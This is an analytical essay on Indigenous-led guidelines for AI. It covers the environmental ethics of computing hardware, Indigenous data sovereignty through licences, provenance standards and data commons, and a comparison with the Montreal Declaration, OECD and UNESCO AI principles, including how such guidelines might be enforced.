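Michelle Brown's virtual-reality eel elder was only a design, but it illustrates computation as a cultural material better than Hua Kiʻi does. In Hua Kiʻi, Hawaiian knowledge mostly changes the words on the screen, whereas in Brown's design Basque protocol determines when the program responds at all. The eel speaks only Basque and teaches according to the moon and the season. A player who arrives at the wrong time may not meet it, or it may swim around them without teaching. A player who quits without ending the session properly may have to rebuild the relationship.

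### Guideline 6: The extended stack

Engineers call the layers of a computer system, from hardware to applications, a "stack". The working group extends the stack to include the earth and culture, with culture as the foundation. Under guideline 6, an ethical evaluation covers all these layers, from extraction to disposal, with "do-no-harm" as its core ethic.

Suzanne Kite's essay "How to Build Anything Ethically", also in the collection Lewis edited, turns this into a procedure. Kite worked it out in discussion with two relatives, Corey Stover and Melita Stover Janis, and the Anishinaabe artist Scott Benesiinaabandan. The essay sets the steps for building a Lakota sweat lodge, a place of prayer and purification, beside those for building a computer to house an AI. The main steps are:

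| Step | Sweat lodge | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeship | Serve as fire keeper for someone else | Consult knowledge keepers with expertise in computing, ethics and mining |
| Need | Establish that people need a place for prayer, ceremony or medicine | Explain why anyone needs the device |
| Stakeholders | Include people, animals, plants, stones and spirits | Include the raw materials, their surroundings, and the communities that supply, build, transport or use the device |
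| Materials | Offer tobacco for the willows and the water | Pay fair wages and restore the land to health |
| Announcement | Hold a feast for the spirit of the new object | Name the computer and introduce it to everyone with a stake in it |
| End of life | Reuse the parts, burn them or return them to the earth | Design for repair, reuse and recycling |

Some of the remaining steps are more like analogies than instructions, such as the comparison between songs in the lodge and algorithms. Kite proposes similar steps for eight "protocol streams", which also cover data collection, programming languages and oversight. The essay draws on teachings within Kite's family. Kite does not expect readers to regard a computer as sacred.

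The second step probably matters most in practice, because it might show that nobody needs the device. Kite's example does not really test this, because the stated need is to host an AI program in an object built in a "Good Way", the Lakota term for acting ethically, which already assumes that somebody needs the AI.

No current AI chip or data centre could meet the do-no-harm rule as written. Kite notes that refining mined metals and minerals produces toxic waste that cannot be recycled, and wants research into devices that use no new material and eventually no mined material. Kite acknowledges that some of the essay's ideas are not yet possible and that others would require a radical change in how technology companies operate. In *Data centers are booming. Indigenous leaders want help protecting their lands*, Gabay (2026) describes the vast amounts of land, energy and water that the largest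 data centres require.

A sweat lodge would also break the rule if it were read literally, since its builders cut willows and use buffalo hide. Kite's protocol permits taking, as long as people give something valuable in return and take in moderation. Corey Stover adds that they should not take what "can't be replaced in a reasonable amount of time", and should look elsewhere before wiping out a family of willows. This is a more workable standard than doing no harm. A chip made of newly mined metal fails it, because ore does not grow back. An old computer that its owners keep repairing would come much closer to meeting it, although it still needs electricity.

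The guideline can also be read as requiring teams to evaluate their systems, with the aim of doing no harm. A team would then list the harms at each layer of the stack, choose the least damaging option and refuse the worst. This is feasible, but a company could publish its list of harms and carry on as before, and the working group sets no threshold at which a project should stop.

The group also does not say how responsibility should vary with power. Hua Kiʻi's developers could hardly choose which mines supplied the metals in their server, whereas a company that buys chips in bulk can put pressure on its suppliers. It seems fair to expect more from the company. The hardest case is a system that serves one Indigenous people but depends on a mine or data centre that damages another's land, because guidelines 3 and 6 then conflict.

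### Guideline 7: Control of data

Guideline 7 calls for Indigenous data sovereignty, which means that Indigenous communities must control how others solicit, collect, analyse and use their data. The communities decide when to protect it and when to share it, who holds the cultural and intellectual property rights, and how to govern those rights.

Suppose a university has an old recording of an elder singing. Privacy law might protect the elder as an individual. Copyright might belong to whoever made the recording. Supporters of open data might encourage the university to put the song online for anyone to use. Under guideline 7, the elder's community would decide who may hear it and for what purpose, even if the singer died long ago and the copyright has expired.

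In *Collective interests, health research ethics and data governance for Indigenous Sámi populations*, Siri and Axelsson (2026) find that Europe's data protection regulation gives individuals strong protection but offers limited safeguards for the collective rights of peoples such as the Sámi. Removing names from health records may protect each patient's privacy, but a researcher could still publish damaging conclusions about the whole community.

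The working group wants to develop the principles of open data further, rather than reject them, so that they respect Indigenous rights and make access fairer and benefits clearer. Creative Commons, which provides open licences, has since worked on this with Local Contexts, a non-profit organisation that helps communities manage their cultural heritage. Smith's *Guidance for Indigenous Collections and Indigenous Data* gives their shared purpose as aligning open licensing with Indigenous data sovereignty. *Guía para la gestión de información y colecciones de origen indígena* (Anderson, Hudson and colleagues, 2026) explains how communities can label digital material to show its origin, protocols and permissions. The guide's cover image, from a film made with the Penobscot Nation, has labels for attribution, outreach and non-commercial use. Such labels inform people who are willing to follow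 them, but do not prevent copying.

Another proposal is the data commons, in which communities set shared conditions for access to their linguistic and cultural data. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) reports that UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, published conclusions favouring this approach in October 2026, after a meeting it convened with Microsoft and The GovLab.

The review of "ownership" and "property" in guideline 7 would go further, since the working group traces both concepts to non-Indigenous legal systems. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports an alternative from the Māori technologist Amber Craig, who sees data as a living taonga (treasure) with its own life force and ancestry, which people look after but do not own. Arista takes a more practical view, in which data sovereignty in the Hawaiian context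 is less about legality than about recognition, and about the money and institutions Hawaiians need to organise and interpret their own knowledge. A community with full legal rights over its archive may still lack people with the time and training to use it.

### CARE, OCAP and the Kaitiakitanga licence

Communities already had other frameworks for controlling data. *IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the best known. The older is OCAP, a set of First Nations principles from Canada that stands for ownership, control, access and possession. OCAP helped shape the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics.

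OCAP and CARE both overlap with guideline 7 on control. OCAP adds possession, so it matters where the data is kept, and CARE puts benefit to the community first. OCAP also begins with ownership, the idea that the working group wants to review. The two positions may be compatible, since a First Nation may find "ownership" the most useful word when it deals with governments and companies that recognise no other claim.

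Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster that built its own speech recognition, has gone beyond principles and written its terms into a licence based on kaitiakitanga, or guardianship. According to Kukutai (2024), the licences for its apps and programming interface draw on tribal protocols to set conditions for access, sharing and use. The interface's terms forbid using it for surveillance, tracking or building collections of Māori language data. The licence for the transcription tool Kaituhi also forbids using the tool to build Māori language models. Te Hiku Media says that simply opening its tools, data and knowledge to everyone would allow Māori to be colonised again, this time digitally.

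Te Hiku Media names itself the guardian of whatever users share through its pronunciation app. It may use the data to improve its own speech models, but only for purposes that fit its values and help to revitalise the language. The licence forbids outsiders from doing the same. This difference is deliberate, and it makes sense because outsiders could otherwise sell the language back to its own people. It also puts great trust in the guardian, so a community that copied this arrangement would need to decide who could overrule the guardian.

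The licence is the most concrete of these instruments, but it depends on the legal system that guideline 7 questions. Te Hiku Media describes its goal as keeping mana, or authority, over data "in a Western construct". A licence is also hard to enforce against someone who never agreed to it, such as a company that finds a copy of a recording on another website.

### Keeping data at home

Some developers avoid this problem by keeping the data local. *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI* (Nichols, 2026) describes a July 2026 gathering at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, where graduates of a seven-week programme for Indigenous participants presented tools designed to run locally within communities. SAI Cheese, an app for preventive dental care, stores health data locally. Portage, an education platform for schoolteachers, starts with a step for agreeing how to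 govern the data. Landlens uses public data to analyse the cumulative effects of land development.

These were proposals for new platforms, so they are better evidence of what designers now aim for than of what communities can sustain, because the machines would need ongoing maintenance.

Where data is stored is also only part of who controls it. At the same event Krystal Tsosie, a Diné (Navajo) geneticist, described companies that use data from Indigenous communities to develop health products those communities cannot obtain or afford. Tsosie wants samples and data to stay on ancestral lands, but she also wants community members to set the research questions and the work to be designed to benefit the community. Otherwise, a server on tribal land could still be used for an outside company's research.

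### Knowledge already in training data

Guideline 7 is hardest to apply to knowledge that companies have already scraped from the web, because the community can no longer control its collection and much of the analysis is already done. The community can still demand deletion. Azin and colleagues report that the Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which forbids unauthorised data mining, demanded this when it found its material in AI repositories.

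Deleting a copy of a dictionary prevents further training on that copy but does not change models already trained on it. What a model learned from the dictionary is spread across its numerical weights, so an engineer cannot remove it like a file. The developer can retrain the model without the material, at great expense, or block certain answers, which leaves most of what the model learned in place. On a strict reading, a model trained on such material without permission violates guideline 7 until the developer retrains it without that material. Disclosure, payment and a promise not to use the material again would be partial remedies.

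A community also has to know what data others have taken from it. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) now has a recommended practice, IEEE 2890, for recording the provenance of Indigenous peoples' data, meaning its origin and history. It sets out how to embed this information digitally so that data stays connected to people and place. IEEE (2025) lists it as an active standard, approved on 10 September 2025 and published on 14 November, more than five years after the project began. *IEEE Provenance*, from GIDA, the alliance behind CARE, explains that the practice covers historical collections as well as new data, and Local Contexts' *First global standard on Indigenous Peoples’ data* adds that it is free to download.

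The practice is voluntary, and recording where data came from does not give anyone the power to refuse its use. The practice should help most with new collections and with archives whose curators can still trace their holdings, but it can do much less for an unlabelled passage in a scraped dataset.

Academic papers pose a particular difficulty because outsiders have published a great deal of Indigenous knowledge in them. Native News Online's *Indigenous Scholars Establish Guidelines for Governance of Indigenous Data in Scholarly Publishing* (2026) reports on new guidance for researchers and publishers from a team led by Lydia Jennings, but decades of earlier papers are already public.

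IKTRACE is a careful attempt to work with that literature. Azin and colleagues worked with Inuit partners to classify knowledge into nine areas, then used language software to find references to Indigenous knowledge in 417 documents on the Canadian Arctic, about 31,000 pages. They used only public texts to avoid intruding on protected knowledge. But the documents date back to 1990, and a public report may contain things that a community never agreed to publish. The team also ran part of the analysis through an outside company's extraction service, which is hard to reconcile with full community control. Experts who work closely with Indigenous communities have checked samples of the results, and the team plans to have communities validate the results later.

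Hua Kiʻi raises the same question on a smaller scale. Its developers scraped the online Hawaiian dictionary, and their account does not mention an agreement with its publishers. Guideline 7 would not necessarily rule this out, since two Hawaiian experts oversaw the work and it was for people learning Hawaiian. But a company could use the same code to scrape the same dictionary and train a commercial model, without asking any Hawaiian how the words should be used.

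## How the guidelines compare with mainstream AI ethics principles

By the time the working group met, governments, companies and professional bodies had published many sets of AI principles. In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena surveyed 84 of them. They found growing agreement on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but much less agreement on what those words meant.

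In the introduction to the position paper that Lewis edited, the working group objects that existing AI ethics declarations put human flourishing above everything else and consider cultural values only after supposedly universal ones. It adds that none of them challenges anthropocentrism, the habit of treating human interests as the only or the highest measure of value. The group blames a "philosophical monoculture" and points out that people have often used universal ethics to push aside the values most important to Indigenous communities.

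Whaanga's *AI: A New (R)Evolution or the New Colonizer for Indigenous Peoples?*, in the same collection, reviews the codes then in circulation. The codes focused on the common good, fairness, privacy and limits on AI's power to hurt or deceive people, and rarely discussed Indigenous rights. The only exception Whaanga names is a 2019 report for the Australian Council of Learned Academies, which covered self-determination and Indigenous data sovereignty. Whaanga fears that AI could speed up the loss of Indigenous languages, but still wants Indigenous peoples to help write the global principles.

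These are sweeping charges. The introduction cites four documents as examples and does not examine any of them closely.

### Human well-being and anthropocentrism

The criticism of putting humans first applies well to the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, since the subtitle of its second version (2017) includes the words "A Vision for Prioritizing Human Well-being".

It fits the *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (Abrassart, Bengio and colleagues, 2018) less well. Under the declaration's first principle, AI must allow the well-being of "all sentient beings" to grow, and people may use it to pursue their preferences only if they do not harm other sentient beings. Human interests still seem to rank highest, though they are not the only ones that count. The preamble bases the principles on people's desire to fulfil their potential, and the glossary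 defines sustainable development as the development of human society within what nature can supply.

Sentience is also a narrower test than kinship, because it leaves out rivers and stones. The two can lead to different answers even about animals. Suppose an Arctic community wanted software to predict where hunters could find caribou. On a strict reading of the declaration, harm to the caribou would count against the software. Under guideline 2, which concerns relationships between humans and non-humans, the question would be whether the hunt respected the community's duties to the caribou.

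Intergovernmental texts have moved some way towards the working group's position. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) from the OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, promotes a "human-centric" approach but also seeks good outcomes for "people and the planet". The OECD added an explicit reference to environmental sustainability in 2024.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which member states adopted in November 2021, lists animal welfare among its concerns. In a flyer about the recommendation, UNESCO names the flourishing of the environment and ecosystems as one of four core values. The working group could not have known this text, and its criticism is now partly out of date. However, what UNESCO calls its "compass" still includes human dignity and well-being.

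The working group has a stronger case when it complains that nobody has offered a radically different way of thinking about AI itself. The OECD describes AI as a "machine-based system" and says people should be able to override, repair or shut it down if it risks causing undue harm. Under the Montréal Declaration, only human beings can be responsible for decisions that follow from an AI's recommendations. The declaration does discourage cruelty towards robots that look or act like people or animals, but this rule appears under the principle of solidarity among people. Neither text discusses what place an AI might have in a community's circle of relationships.

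Guideline 3 gives communities priority by making AI systems accountable to them "first and foremost". This priority may also be anthropocentric, depending on whether a community counts its land and animals as members.

### Culture and Indigenous rights

The Montréal Declaration gives cultural diversity its own principle and requires developers to consider it from the moment they conceive an algorithm. It also states that its principles reflect the culture of the society that produced them, and offers them as a basis for dialogue between cultures. This is more modest than the working group's description suggests. UNESCO is closer to that description because it aims for a "universal framework of values". It also includes respect for cultural diversity among its objectives.

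A developer could follow the declaration by making a product suit many kinds of user, without questioning whether the original design was neutral. Under guideline 5, no design is neutral, so developers have to examine their own culture as well as the users'.

The guidelines almost certainly draw on the Montreal Declaration. Both texts aim to guide AI towards "morally and socially desirable ends" and address any person, organisation or company that wants to develop AI responsibly. They also state, in nearly the same words, that their lists have no hierarchy. The introduction to the position paper cites the declaration, and Lewis works in Montreal. The borrowing is confined to the opening of the guidelines, but it is clearer evidence of how they were drafted than most of the workshop notes.

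The two texts can also conflict. The declaration forbids public institutions from using AI to promote or discredit a particular idea of the good life, whereas the working group defines "ethical" in terms of Indigenous ideas of the good life. The ban could protect Indigenous people from pressure to assimilate into a dominant majority, but it could also stop an Indigenous government from using AI to teach children its own values.

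The fictional tourist app in "Dreams of Kuanoʻo" would break another of the declaration's rules, which forbids using oppressive surveillance or incentives to impose a way of life. This rule gives outsiders a protection that guideline 3 does not.

Whaanga's observation about Indigenous rights is still largely accurate. Neither the Montréal Declaration nor the OECD text names Indigenous peoples, even after the OECD's 2024 revision. The preamble to UNESCO's text does note the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, in a long list of international instruments. It also warns against neglecting local knowledge, but in a passage about low- and middle-income countries, whereas most of the communities at the Honolulu workshops live in rich countries.

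### Where the texts agree and differ

The table compares the guidelines with two mainstream texts.

| | Guidelines | Montréal Declaration | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Indigenous communities and their human and non-human relations | All sentient beings, and ecosystems | People and the planet |
| Who can demand answers | The community first | Public authorities, stakeholders and people affected | People affected can challenge outputs |
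| Control of data | Collective | Individual | Mainly individual, through privacy and data protection |
| Scope of harm | From extracting materials to returning them to the earth | From extraction to disposal | From planning a system to retiring it, with a general aim of protecting nature |
| Status of AI | Part of the circle of relationships, in a place each community decides | A system that cannot bear responsibility | A machine-based system under human oversight |
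| Validity | Local, with some protocols shared more widely | Rooted in one society, offered for international dialogue | Common to all countries that adhere |

The guidelines and mainstream principles overlap more on physical harm than the position paper implies. The Montréal Declaration already covered damage to ecosystems from mining to disposal, and called for repair, recycling and acceptable working conditions throughout. Guideline 6 is stricter because its core ethic is to do no harm, whereas the declaration calls on developers to minimise harm.

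The OECD's accountability principle ties people's duties to their role and their ability to act, which guideline 6 does not do.

The guidelines and the mainstream texts disagree most sharply over data. Under the declaration, individuals should be free to donate their personal data to research. But a person who donates genetic data also reveals information about their relatives, and under guideline 7 their community would have a say in the donation. Both mainstream texts also encourage open data for AI. The OECD suggests using data trusts to share data safely, and a community could perhaps run one on its own terms.

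Mainstream principles also cover privacy, explainability and security, which the seven guidelines do not mention, although explainability appears in the workshop notes. A community choosing a system to read medical scans would want to know how often the system was wrong and whether a doctor could check its reasoning. Guideline 3 might cover this under "relevant support", but the OECD principles address reliability and explanation directly. A developer working with a community would probably need both the guidelines and a set of mainstream principles.

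### How experts interpret the same values

The working group's criticism would matter less if everyone understood words such as "privacy" and "fairness" in the same way. For *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts from 10 countries, including two in New Zealand, and asked them to define five common values (bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy) based on their own cultural context.

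The experts did not reject the values, but many gave them different meanings. They described privacy as something families and communities negotiate together, and one participant complained that privacy laws recognise only the individual. They associated transparency more with earning trust than with publishing technical details. In one example, farmers asked how an AI tool predicted rain, and became uneasy about sharing their data when nobody could explain. Participants judged fairness partly by whether people could use a system, since many communities lack smartphones or reliable electricity.

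The account of privacy closely matches guideline 7. The researchers also warn that consulting communities without giving them a veto can become "participatory extraction", in which developers use local knowledge to improve a global product but keep all the authority. This is a good reason to read the partnership in guideline 1 as including the right to refuse.

The study provides little evidence about Indigenous communities in particular. The researchers contacted 62 suitable experts, partly through social media, and chose them partly for convenience. They do not claim that the 14 they interviewed represent their cultures. Asking people to define a value from their own cultural context also encourages them to stress cultural differences. The paper attributes its clearest statement about Māori privacy to a participant it lists as being in Bangladesh, so it is unclear who made the statement.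 The researchers cite the position paper as earlier work but did not test the guidelines.

### Ethics or epistemology

Adding more principles may not help much if the same word leads to different systems in different places. Lewis later took this argument further with Whaanga and Ceyda Yolgörmez in *Abundant intelligences*, where they write that the AI industry and the academics who work with it have "an epistemology problem" rather than an ethics problem. They mean that AI's failings come partly from what its builders count as knowledge.

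According to the paper, computer systems are usually built on the assumptions that the user is an individual who puts personal well-being first, that culture is a side effect, and that a text can be separated from its context. Engineers who share these assumptions may follow every ethical rule and still build a system that cannot recognise trust, care or community.

The paper also traces the history of the definition of intelligence that it criticises for neglecting relationships. The researchers who wrote that definition drew on a statement published in a newspaper in 1994 that also ranked racial groups by average IQ. This history is a good reason to examine the definition, but a definition with a bad source can still be sound.

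Hua Kiʻi supports the argument, since its team worked carefully and still had to build on English labels. Other failings seem to be ordinary ethical ones. A company that takes a community's recordings without asking may understand what they mean to the community, and an AI built on Lakota ideas would still need mined metal. Calling the problem "not an ethics problem" is therefore an overstatement, but it is fair to say that ethical rules cannot correct assumptions nobody has noticed.

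The Abundant Intelligences programme tries to change those assumptions by building things. Its work includes looking for ways to combine Indigenous and computational knowledge, imagining future AI systems, and making prototypes. In Hawaiʻi, a team is designing tools to help people make decisions about soil. Existing farm software is designed mainly for productivity, but the team wants to combine soil science with Hawaiian knowledge and support a reciprocal relationship between people and land. A team at Bard College in New York State studies Lakota art and song, and how people might create things with AI through dreams.

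The programme also plans to develop Indigenous-centred design guidelines with the communities involved. These could eventually serve as a second version, informed by several years of building AI systems. The paper warns that the gap between the two kinds of knowledge may prove too wide, and that many communities are wary of sharing theirs with universities and companies. It presents a plan rather than results, so it does not yet show that Indigenous knowledge leads to better AI.

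### Tests and enforcement

A practical objection to the guidelines is that nobody could fail them, because they contain no tests or thresholds. The position paper calls them "suggestions". Participants at the first workshop had raised the question of whether the rules should be binding, since the notes on governance include the entry "Binding legal rules? Softer ethical framework". The guidelines take the softer approach without explaining why.

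Mainstream principles are usually no more binding than the guidelines. The OECD recommendation has no legal force, and UNESCO asks states to apply its recommendation voluntarily. But both organisations can put pressure on governments in other ways, and the working group has no comparable means of doing so. The OECD, for example, expects adhering countries to do their best to implement its recommendation, and it must report regularly on progress. Its 2024 report led to a revision of the recommendation that year.

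The Montréal Declaration is not binding either, but some of its rules are specific enough to check. For example, people should be able to tell whether they are talking to a chatbot or a person, and only human beings may make the decision to kill.

Tests for AI should come from each community, because a single threshold for everybody would have undermined the working group's emphasis on locality. Luke Munn has proposed assessing AI with "five tests" that the Māori scholar Hirini Moko Mead drew from Māori principles to judge contentious issues. Tests like these can be more exact because they belong to one body of knowledge, but for the same reason a Cree community could not simply copy them. Te Hiku Media's licence, another example, gives local principles some legal force.

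This still leaves a gap for communities that have not written their own rules and may not have the time or money to do so. The working group could have filled part of that gap without dictating anyone's values by requiring every project to name a community body with the power to stop the project. Anyone could check whether that body existed, and each community could decide when to use the power.

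Governments could also make the guidelines enforceable by writing them into law or into their contracts for buying AI. The OECD principles show little sign of the guidelines' influence. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States are all OECD members, but the revised text does not mention Indigenous peoples or collective control of data. The IEEE's standard for recording the origins of Indigenous data and UNESCO's support for data commons are both consistent with guideline 7, but they are also consistent with the wider movement for data sovereignty, so neither should be credited to the guidelines.

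### Local rules for worldwide systems

A deeper objection is that local ethics cannot govern technology that people use everywhere. A company could not redesign one model for thousands of communities, and some of their rules would contradict one another.

Someone has to interpret universal principles too, so the objection is wrong to assume that they avoid this problem. A participant from Ghana told Oguine and colleagues that people there see nudity differently and have different laws, yet companies that moderate online content "bring their own rules". Those rules may apply worldwide, but they come from a particular place. Much of the disagreement is therefore about who should interpret a shared value, and the guidelines give a clear answer for systems made with Indigenous communities.

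Oguine and colleagues suggest that communities interpret values locally while broader institutions coordinate. The working group's guidelines are compatible with this, because the group asks for systems that connect to global contexts (guideline 1) and allows protocols that many peoples share (guideline 4).

The division works best for matters a community can control within its own territory, such as how a school uses a language app or who may hear a recording, and much less well when harm crosses borders. If one community allowed an AI system to choose whom to kill, or released software that could attack hospitals, people elsewhere would have good reason to object, even if local protocol permitted it. Rules against such uses have to apply to everyone, and the guidelines do not say who should write them or what should happen when they conflict with a community's own rules.
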